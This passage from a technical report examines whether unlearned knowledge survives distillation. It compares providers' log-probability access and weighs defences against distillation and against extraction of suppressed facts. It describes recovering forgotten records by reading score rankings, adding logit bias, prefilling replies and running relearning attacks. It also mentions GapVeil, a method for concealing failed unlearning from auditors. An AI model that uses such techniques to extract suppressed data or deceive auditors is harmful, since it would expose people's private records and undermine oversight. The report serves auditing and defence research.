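Distillation can also fail to pass on some of the teacher's knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has actually lost the knowledge. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages.

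A bilingual model trained to match an oracle model's outputs did so almost perfectly, but when both were retrained on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster. A new student with random weights, trained to match the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. An arithmetic experiment that aimed to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division gave the same result. Models with nearly identical outputs can therefore retain different amounts of knowledge. In these experiments, the difference came from the student's starting weights.

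In practice, a developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with an unlearned model. Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, has two steps:

1. Suppress the skill with an ordinary unlearning method. They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly on the forget set.
2. Train a randomly initialised model of the same design to match the suppressed model's output distribution on the original training data, including the Korean text or the multiplication problems.

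They then tried to restore the skill by training on the forget set for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and reported the best recovery. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was poor. It solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the others, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt.

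This protection takes a lot of compute, because the student needs as many training steps as the original model. But filtering requires labels for the whole training set, while this method needs them for less than 0.01% of the data, to carry out the unlearning step.

A cheaper variant, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), damages the suppressed model instead of starting again:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

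N is a set of random weights, α is the fraction of each old weight to discard, and β sets the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. Distillation from the undamaged suppressed model then restores the abilities worth keeping. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation.

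The method worked less well on a realistic model. For WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25. Hazardous knowledge returned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but MMLU accuracy fell by about five percentage points, a trade-off similar to that of other robust methods. At α = 0.6, MMLU accuracy fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The researchers blame a lack of training, since they repaired the model with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google used to train it. In the language experiment, α = 0.6 had needed about 35% of the original data.

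### Why the results differ

The experiments that found leaks and the one that found protection differ in several ways at once.

| | GPT-2 and random sequences | MNIST auxiliary outputs | Unlearn-and-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the teacher still use the knowledge? | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Student's starting weights | Same pretrained model | Same as the teacher's | New random weights |
| Inputs for distillation | Part of the memorised set | Noise | Both kept and forgotten material |
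| Temperature | 20 | Not the main variable | None listed, so presumably 1 |
| What the test measures | Individual memorised labels | A general skill | How fast a general skill returns |

The first row explains much of the conflict. Soft labels describe a teacher's outputs, and in the first two experiments the teacher could still use the knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, unlearning had removed most of it from the outputs. Traces remained in the teacher's weights, but the student started with new weights and so didn't inherit them.

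Starting weights matter most when the outputs are uninformative. The MNIST student needs to start from the same weights as the teacher, and the bilingual model kept its Korean because its starting weights already encoded it. But the linear classifier can recover memorised labels from any starting weights, because the teacher's logits determine the solution. Starting a student from new weights therefore blocks knowledge hidden in the teacher's layers, but not knowledge still present in the teacher's logits.

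MaxEnt raised the teacher's average loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 12.4. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary would score 12.5, so the teacher's soft labels for Korean were almost uniform and carried little information. Gradient difference raised the loss above 30, which means the correct tokens typically had a probability below one in ten trillion. That is far below uniform, so their low rank could have revealed them, as in Hu and colleagues' audit. Temperature affects whether a student learns about these lowest-ranked tokens.

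At a temperature of 1, the student would learn almost nothing about that position. Once its own probability for a token has dropped to one in a million, the gradient on that token's logit is no more than a millionth, whether the teacher ranks the token last or merely low. At a temperature of 20, a gap of 30 between two logits shrinks to 1.5, and training would strongly push the student to match it. High-temperature distillation might therefore produce a student from which inverse greedy decoding could also recover answers. Lee and colleagues didn't examine ranks, so their results don't show whether this happens.

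Data coverage has a similar effect. Their small-model students trained on the forgotten material itself, with soft labels from the suppressed model, and so learned the suppression directly. If a developer left that material out, the student might still infer it from related inputs, as Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognize the digit 3 without training on any 3s.

Slow relearning of a language is weak evidence that distillation would protect a personal record. Korean is a broad skill that takes many examples to learn, so a few leaked associations would hardly speed up relearning. A single postcode takes only about 24 bits to specify, so even a small leak could reveal it.

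### Testing for forgotten facts

None of these studies distils the full logits of an unlearned language model and then tests the student for specific forgotten facts. The closest test uses image classifiers. In *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships*, Sui, Hu and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget the labels of selected photos, then used the unlearned models as teachers. One data set contained photos of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten photos for four unlearning methods, when the attacker could see the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

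| Unlearning method | Unlearned teacher | Student after plain distillation | Student after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary unlearning | 8.4% | 12.8% | 85.6% |
| SalUn | 12.8% | 10.8% | 71.2% |
| UNSC | 30.4% | 32.0% | 66.0% |
| Fisher forgetting | 22.4% | 16.8% | 38.8% |

Plain distillation mostly passed the teacher's gaps in knowledge to the student, as it did for Lee and colleagues. The recovery came from an extra step. Sui and colleagues picked the photos that the teacher and student labelled most confidently, took equal numbers for each breed, and retrained the student on those labels.

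Even the high figures could reflect the student's ability to recognise breeds, rather than recovered information about individual photos. The forget set contained only about half of the training photos of each affected breed, so the teacher could still recognise those breeds. The original model correctly labelled 89.5% of test photos it had never seen, so a good classifier could label most of the forgotten photos without having memorised any of them. Testing a student taught by a model retrained without the forgotten photos would show how much of the apparent recovery came from recognising breeds.

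A test for language models would need facts that nobody can infer, such as Hu and colleagues' invented postcodes and social insurance numbers. It would also need separate teachers for gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, and each student should be compared with one distilled from a retrained model.

The most informative test would start the student from the base model's weights before it learned the records. If unlearning only suppressed the records, the difference between the teacher's weights and the base model's still includes much of what the teacher learned. The theorem on shared starting weights suggests that distillation could move the student some way towards what the teacher learned. Comparing this student with others that start from random weights, or from another model family, would show whether the shared starting weights were responsible.

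Researchers could then vary the temperature, the number of scores the student sees and the questions used for distillation. The choice of questions determines whether distillation can reveal more than a direct audit. Someone who can ask the teacher about a forgotten record and see all the scores doesn't need a student, because they can search the ranking themselves. Distillation would reveal more only if the student learned about records that its training questions never covered. The same test would help a developer who trains a new model on an old model's outputs and wants to know whether the new model learns deleted records.

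## What providers disclose and what restricting it achieves

The makers of closed models now return fewer of the scores needed to search the bottom of a ranking or train a student model on soft labels. Between 2025 and late 2026, OpenAI and Google stopped returning log-probabilities for several of their newer models. This makes it harder to read a suppressed answer from the scores, but does much less to stop someone who collects the model's text outputs. It also removes measurements that customers and outside researchers relied on.

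### What the main APIs return

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Developers could get the log-probability of each chosen token and of the top 1 to 20 alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Later models lack the feature. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that it worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. The reply, apparently from Google's support staff, said this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than reference documentation, but it agrees with what J_Kvt observed.

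OpenAI's practice has changed several times. The first GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, rejected requests for log-probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described having to remove the option after switching to GPT-5 mini, and another user replied that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered it since o1-preview. GPT-5.1 then introduced a setting that turns reasoning off, and some log-probabilities were available again with that setting.

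In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users compared the later models. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, the most they tried. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but failed when a user asked for two or more alternatives. Someone later got 20 from GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The failures returned a general server error rather than the message OpenAI uses for forbidden requests, so they look more like faults than policy.

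OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor custom temperature and top-p values. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these options unless reasoning is off. GPT-6.1 Sol, like Astra, has no setting that turns reasoning off, so it doesn't return log-probabilities either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do let developers turn reasoning off, which implies that they can still return log-probabilities when it is off, although OpenAI doesn't state this outright.

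An opinion article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Anthropic has never returned log-probabilities, that OpenAI provides none for GPT-5 models, and that Google provides the top 20. The claim about OpenAI conflicts with the forum tests of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the claim about Google conflicts with the reply about Gemini 3.X. The article may describe different models or an earlier date.

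Hosts of open-weight models have less reason to withhold token probabilities, because anyone with the weights can compute them. DeepInfra, one such host, offers between 1 and 20 alternatives per token, according to its *Log Probabilities*.

| Models | Log-probabilities returned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Official documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently some, with reasoning off | Implied by official documentation |
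| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Some, with reasoning off | Users' tests |
| First GPT-5 models | None | Users' reports |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on Vertex AI | Up to 20 alternatives | Official documentation |
| Gemini 3.X | None | Forum reply and a user's test |
| Claude | None | Opinion article |
| Open-weight models on DeepInfra | Up to 20 alternatives | Official documentation |

Other settings affect what a user can learn from text alone. One contributor to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* believed that OpenAI had previously fixed top-p at 0.98 for some GPT-5 models. In the earlier example with 100,000 tokens, the 20 most likely tokens had a combined probability of 0.98, so under this setting no other token could appear, however many replies a user collected. A fixed top-p can therefore hide a suppressed answer more completely than removing the scores.

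Some APIs also let a developer supply the opening of a reply, which Hu and colleagues' audit of forgotten records requires. According to O'Reilly's article, Anthropic's API dropped this option with the Claude 4.6 models. Without it, an auditor can't easily get a model past the point where it would refuse, even if the API returns every score.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Neither the GPT-6 documentation nor the reply about Gemini gives a reason for withholding log-probabilities. OpenAI's error message for the first GPT-5 models said only that reasoning models don't support them. The article on O'Reilly's site attributes the restriction to concern about distillation, since a student model learns less from each example without log-probabilities. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference.

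Another guess, from a contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, is that OpenAI had been running a separate softmax to produce the published numbers and probably abandoned the idea. That softmax would have hidden special tokens and masked the probability of any chosen token ranked below the top 20. The mask would have stopped users from forcing a hidden token into the output and reading its score. OpenAI and Google had earlier limited logit bias after researchers used it to extract model parameters, which is the best-documented motive for a restriction.

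Reasoning models also have a technical problem with log-probabilities. They write a hidden chain of reasoning r before the answer a, so the probability of an answer to question x is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

An API that returned the answer's log-probability would report only how likely the answer was given the one chain of reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose the reasoning reaches one answer in 70% of runs and another in 30%, and the model then writes its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The user would see 0.99 for either answer. This would be a sensible reason to withhold the number, or at least to label it carefully, but no provider has cited it in these documents.

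### Distillation through text and reasoning

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Fortune (2026) reported these as allegations. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies.

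All these exchanges consisted of text. The campaigns collected examples of coding, tool use and reasoning, and DeepSeek's accounts also had Claude grade answers against a rubric for use in reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't mention log-probabilities in its description of them, and its API apparently didn't provide any. The campaigns are evidence that text is valuable to competitors, but they don't show that anyone has copied the low-probability tail of a model's output distribution or recovered what a provider had suppressed.

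Anthropic argues that models distilled from another model's outputs are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because a student that learns from a million coding exchanges sees few harmful requests and therefore few refusals, so it can learn to code without learning when to refuse. But the teacher displays its coding skill openly. If unlearning has stopped the teacher from writing a fact, its ordinary text about other subjects is a poor source for that fact.

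In 2026, Anthropic restricted how developers can handle Claude's reasoning. Its API returns this reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back with each new message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, editing the earlier conversation could make Claude print the hidden reasoning. The API now checks that everything before a block is unchanged. If it has changed, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models.

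The change affects developers who rewrite earlier turns for legitimate reasons, such as shortening a long conversation. They must either adapt their software or let the API drop the reasoning, which can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. As in its earlier report, Anthropic's stated reason for the change is that distilled systems can gain capabilities without the safeguards. This argument concerns reasoning, so it isn't an official explanation for withholding log-probabilities.

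### Truncated and rounded scores

Research on defending a model's text output has gone further than research on defending its scores. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences against student models trained on a teacher's logits as largely unexplored. The available experiments measure how well different restrictions protect a skill, an image or a model's design, but none measures how well they protect an unlearned fact.

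Cutting off the lowest scores reduced what classifiers could infer about an image and what student models could learn about held-out memorised items. But *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from such a limit for services that combine a public base model with a private adapter, a small set of weights trained for a particular task. An auditor runs the base model locally, sends the same inputs to the service and uses the differences between the scores to infer the kind of adapter and its approximate rank.

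With full logits, the auditor identified the adapter type 41.7% of the time (chance is 25%) and the rank category 77.8% of the time (chance is 33%). Rounding the logits to two decimal places changed neither accuracy. Limiting the output to the top k changed neither in one comparison, but in another it raised accuracy to 50% for adapter type and lowered it to 66.7% for rank. Returning only labels reduced both to chance. Combining coarser rounding with a top-k limit reduced accuracy to 25% for adapter type and 44.4% for rank, but it also lowered the service's usefulness score by about 10%.

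These percentages match 5 out of 12 and 7 out of 9, so the samples were probably tiny. Guessing would identify five or more of 12 adapters about 16% of the time, so the first result is weak evidence of a leak. The result for rank is much harder to explain by luck. Yao and colleagues also report that returning only labels caused no loss of usefulness in one comparison and a loss of 0.167 in the other.

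Showing users only the top-k token scores may protect a single fact better than it protects an adapter's design. An adapter changes the scores of many tokens on many inputs, so a few visible scores can still reveal a pattern. A suppressed fact such as a postcode affects a handful of tokens after one particular question, and users can't see those tokens' scores directly if they fall outside the top k.

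Rounding probabilities to two decimal places hides more about unlikely tokens than rounding log-probabilities does. In the five-token example, suppressed token A has a log-probability of −6.44 and token E has −3.44, so the two are still easy to distinguish after rounding. Rounding the probabilities instead turns A's 0.0016 into 0.00. In a large vocabulary, nearly every token in the tail would round to zero, which would hide the order of the suppressed answers. Customers who only want to know whether the top answer has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9 would be almost unaffected.

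### Random noise

A provider can instead return every score but make each one less accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, add random noise to the logits of accounts that a provider suspects of distillation, while other customers get normal scores. They first measure the gap between the top two logits on a set of test questions and take the median, S. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, they express its strength as

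$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}$$

Scaling the noise this way makes its effect similar across models. A provider chooses how much accuracy a suspected account should keep, and a fitted curve gives the amount of noise. For eight language models answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the resulting accuracy differed from the target by 1.4% on average.

An experiment to test the effect on distillation used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and three smaller Qwen models as students. The students learned from the teacher's scores for the four option letters on 12,042 multiple-choice questions.

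| Scores given to students | Teacher's accuracy | 0.5B student | 1.5B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | – | 44.1% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| Without noise | 72.0% | 51.1% | 62.1% | 67.8% |
| Noise, 95% target | 68.2% | 48.9% | 61.7% | 67.9% |
| Noise, 85% target | 61.2% | 48.3% | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| Noise, 75% target | 53.1% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 62.9% |

Mild noise hardly affected the two larger students. The strongest noise eliminated their gains, but it lowered the teacher's score by 19 percentage points and changed its top choice on 39% of questions. A customer flagged by mistake would be using a much worse model. Wang and colleagues argue that this is still gentler than a ban, and they recommend an appeals process and regular checks of the system that flags accounts.

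Noise also works unevenly across the ranking. When two logits are a distance Δ apart, the chance that they keep their order is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. In the five-token example after suppression, B leads C by 1, and A trails E by 3. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes C overtake B about 24% of the time, but lifts A above E less than 2% of the time. A provider could therefore spoil many ordinary answers and still leave a heavily suppressed one in last place.

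A user can also reduce noise in the scores by sending the same question repeatedly and averaging the results, since independent errors tend to cancel. In a test with image classifiers, a student model trained on noisy scores reached 50.0% accuracy with one query per image, 56.9% with four and 60.4% with 16, compared with 60.5% without noise. When the noise depended only on the input, so that repeating a query returned the same scores, accuracy was still only 50.3% with 16 queries.

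Someone who wants a single fact can get around this defence more easily than someone copying a whole model, because they can reword one question a dozen ways and average the results. Copying a model would require doing that for tens of thousands of inputs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording weakens the defence and leave its effect on free-form text for future work.

### Label-only output and query limits

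Returning only the chosen answer removes the scores, and in the adapter study it was the only restriction that consistently reduced inference to chance. It gives much less protection against distillation. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, a student trained only on the labels that the teacher chose without added noise also reached 60.5% accuracy, close to the teacher's 64.0% on test images. About 25,000 images were enough for the student to do this without the scores.

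When a provider returns only text and hides the token probabilities, the main way to find suppressed answers is to sample repeatedly. Someone would need about 690,000 replies for an even chance of seeing a one-in-a-million token, compared with 69 for a one-in-a-hundred token. Hiding probabilities therefore protects strongly suppressed answers much better than weakly suppressed ones.

Query limits can slow down sampling and averaging, but reading one fact from scores takes very few calls. When APIs still computed log-probabilities after applying a logit bias, about 30 calls would have been enough to rank the possible characters in a postcode, and any quota that allowed normal use would have allowed that many.

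A quota per account is also weak against organised distillation. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged just under 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business might make in an afternoon. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Anthropic therefore looks for coordination between accounts, shares technical indicators with other companies and has tightened checks on the educational, research and start-up programmes that fraudulent accounts most often exploited. These measures don't reduce the information in replies to legitimate customers, but they depend on telling those customers apart from distillers.

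### Changes to the text itself

Because text is enough for distillation, some providers consider altering the text they return. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine such changes, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. Jiang trained the student on 10,000 of the teacher's replies after having a separate model paraphrase them, replacing some with deliberate errors, removing the written reasoning, or cutting off long replies. The table shows the strongest version of each change and one milder length limit. The last column, calculated from Jiang's figures, gives the accuracy paying customers would get from the altered replies.

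| Change to the teacher's replies | Student, maths | Student, programming | Teacher, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% |
| Errors in 30% of replies | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 75.2% |

Removing the reasoning was the only restriction that clearly hurt the student, and it did so only in mathematics. It hurt customers even more. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance, since the tests have only 500 mathematics problems and 164 programming problems. Paraphrasing did not hurt the student, but it lowered the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12% because the rewriting broke some of the code.

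The main results omit the student's scores before training, which makes them hard to interpret. If the student could already solve two-thirds of the mathematics problems, a high score afterwards doesn't show that it learned anything from the teacher. Both models also belong to the Qwen family, and Jiang notes that distillation might be harder between unrelated models. Still, the experiment shows how difficult it will be for Anthropic to develop the safeguards it has promised, which would make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers.

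Paraphrasing a model's answers, limiting their length or adding random errors would not reliably hide a fact that unlearning was meant to remove. A birth year, for example, survives paraphrasing and fits within any length limit. Random errors would make each answer less certain, but a user could ask again, and customers would also get some wrong answers to unrelated questions.

### What customers and researchers lose

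Developers use log-probabilities to decide when to trust a model. In one of Dong's examples, Gemini labels a lukewarm restaurant review as neutral with a log-probability of −0.0214, which is a probability of 97.9%. A developer could accept only labels above 90% and send the others to a person, or flag cases where the top two labels have similar probabilities. The developer who complained about GPT-5 mini had been using log-probabilities to judge whether answers based on retrieved documents were reliable.

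These thresholds work only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write it, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. Developers can check calibration on questions with known answers, but they need the probabilities to do so. Someone who sees only the text can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, which takes more queries and is less precise.

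Counting replies is an especially inefficient way to detect an unannounced change to a model. If an update lowers the probability of an answer from 0.60 to 0.55, a user would need about 1,500 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. With log-probabilities, the user could detect it with one query to each version, provided the change is larger than the small variations between the provider's machines.

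Fuller scores can also identify a particular version of a model. Yao and colleagues used the differences from a public base model to tell whether two sets of outputs came from the same private adapter or from two adapters trained separately for the same task. When they set the test to recognise 95% of true matches, it wrongly matched 10% of the other pairs. The final test covered only five services, all based on BERT, an older language model, and relied on full logits. A provider might consider this a leak of confidential information, but a customer might use it to confirm that the model they tested is still the one they are paying for.

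Withholding scores also makes safety research harder to repeat. Jones and colleagues used Claude's log-probabilities, which ordinary customers can't obtain, to forecast rare harmful outputs. Outsiders could still sample replies and count the harmful ones, but calculating an output's probability directly is most useful when the output is too rare for sampling to find. Researchers who can't set the temperature or top-p will struggle to compare their results with earlier studies, since both settings strongly affect how often suppressed answers return.

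The article on O'Reilly's site argues that providers should return at least the top 20 log-probabilities, including those for the reasoning, because developers are using these models in medicine and law. It accepts that distillation is a concern but treats withholding log-probabilities as a policy choice, since returning them would take almost no computation. The campaigns against Claude support part of this argument, because competitors distilled it on a large scale without log-probabilities. Withholding them therefore doesn't prevent distillation, though it may slow it.

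### Checking an unlearning claim from outside

If a provider announces that its model has forgotten someone's records, auditors can't confirm it from the model's text alone. A refusal looks the same whether the record is gone or is still the second most likely answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the general point. Providers can widen access by degrees, and each degree lets auditors answer different questions.

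Public top-k access would be enough to catch some failed removals. If the forgotten answer regularly appears in the top 20 and similar facts about invented people don't, the provider has not removed it. Its absence from the list wouldn't confirm removal, because the answer could still be in the model but ranked last. Top-k access also has more everyday uses than any other form of disclosure, and rounding the probabilities would limit what it reveals about the tail.

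Providers could give vetted auditors full logits. To check 20 forgotten six-character postcodes, an auditor who can supply the start of each answer needs one distribution per character, or 120 in total. Extracting the subspace of a model whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers takes at least 4,096 distributions, and distillation usually takes many more. A quota of a few hundred would therefore allow the audit while protecting most of what the provider wants to keep secret, as long as auditors don't pool their data.

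A quota can't protect the people in the records, since six distributions could reveal someone's postcode. Auditors should therefore test invented records wherever possible. The provider would add these to the training data and later unlearn them with the real ones, using the same method. But a provider that knows which records are invented could unlearn those more carefully. Records learned from repeated, uniform sentences may also be easier to find, or to remove, than facts scattered across the web.

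The third option is for the provider to run the tests and publish the results. It already has the weights and the deletion requests, and with enough resources it could retrain a smaller model as a control. It could report how often the right answer ranks first, last and in between without releasing any records. Suppose the right digit ranks last of the ten possible digits in eight of 20 tests. If the digits are independent, a model with no information about them would rank the right one last that often in only about one of 2,400 such sets of tests, so even a short table of ranks can reveal a failure.

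The drawback is that the provider is checking its own work. It could choose a favourable test, look only at the top of the ranking, or test the unlearned weights while a different system answers customers. The last is plausible because GapVeil, a method for hiding signs of unlearning, has the original model write every reply. Published results would be more convincing if an outside body chose the records and measures, and could repeat a sample of the tests on the system customers use.

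For most claims, combining these options seems better than using one alone. The provider could give customers a short list of rounded probabilities and publish rank distributions with a control, and a few vetted auditors could check those distributions with full logits. To check a claim that information is gone from the model, auditors would also need its activations and permission to retrain a copy, because no set of output scores can rule out knowledge that survives in the inner layers. The provider could allow this on its own machines without handing over the weights.

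### Open-weight models

None of these restrictions protects a model whose weights are public. DeepInfra may return only 20 alternatives for DeepSeek-V3, but anyone with enough hardware can run the model and compute every score, add any logit bias, supply the start of a reply and read the inner layers. A provider cannot suspend that person's account or add noise to the scores. Only changes the developer made to the weights before release can protect a person's records in these models.
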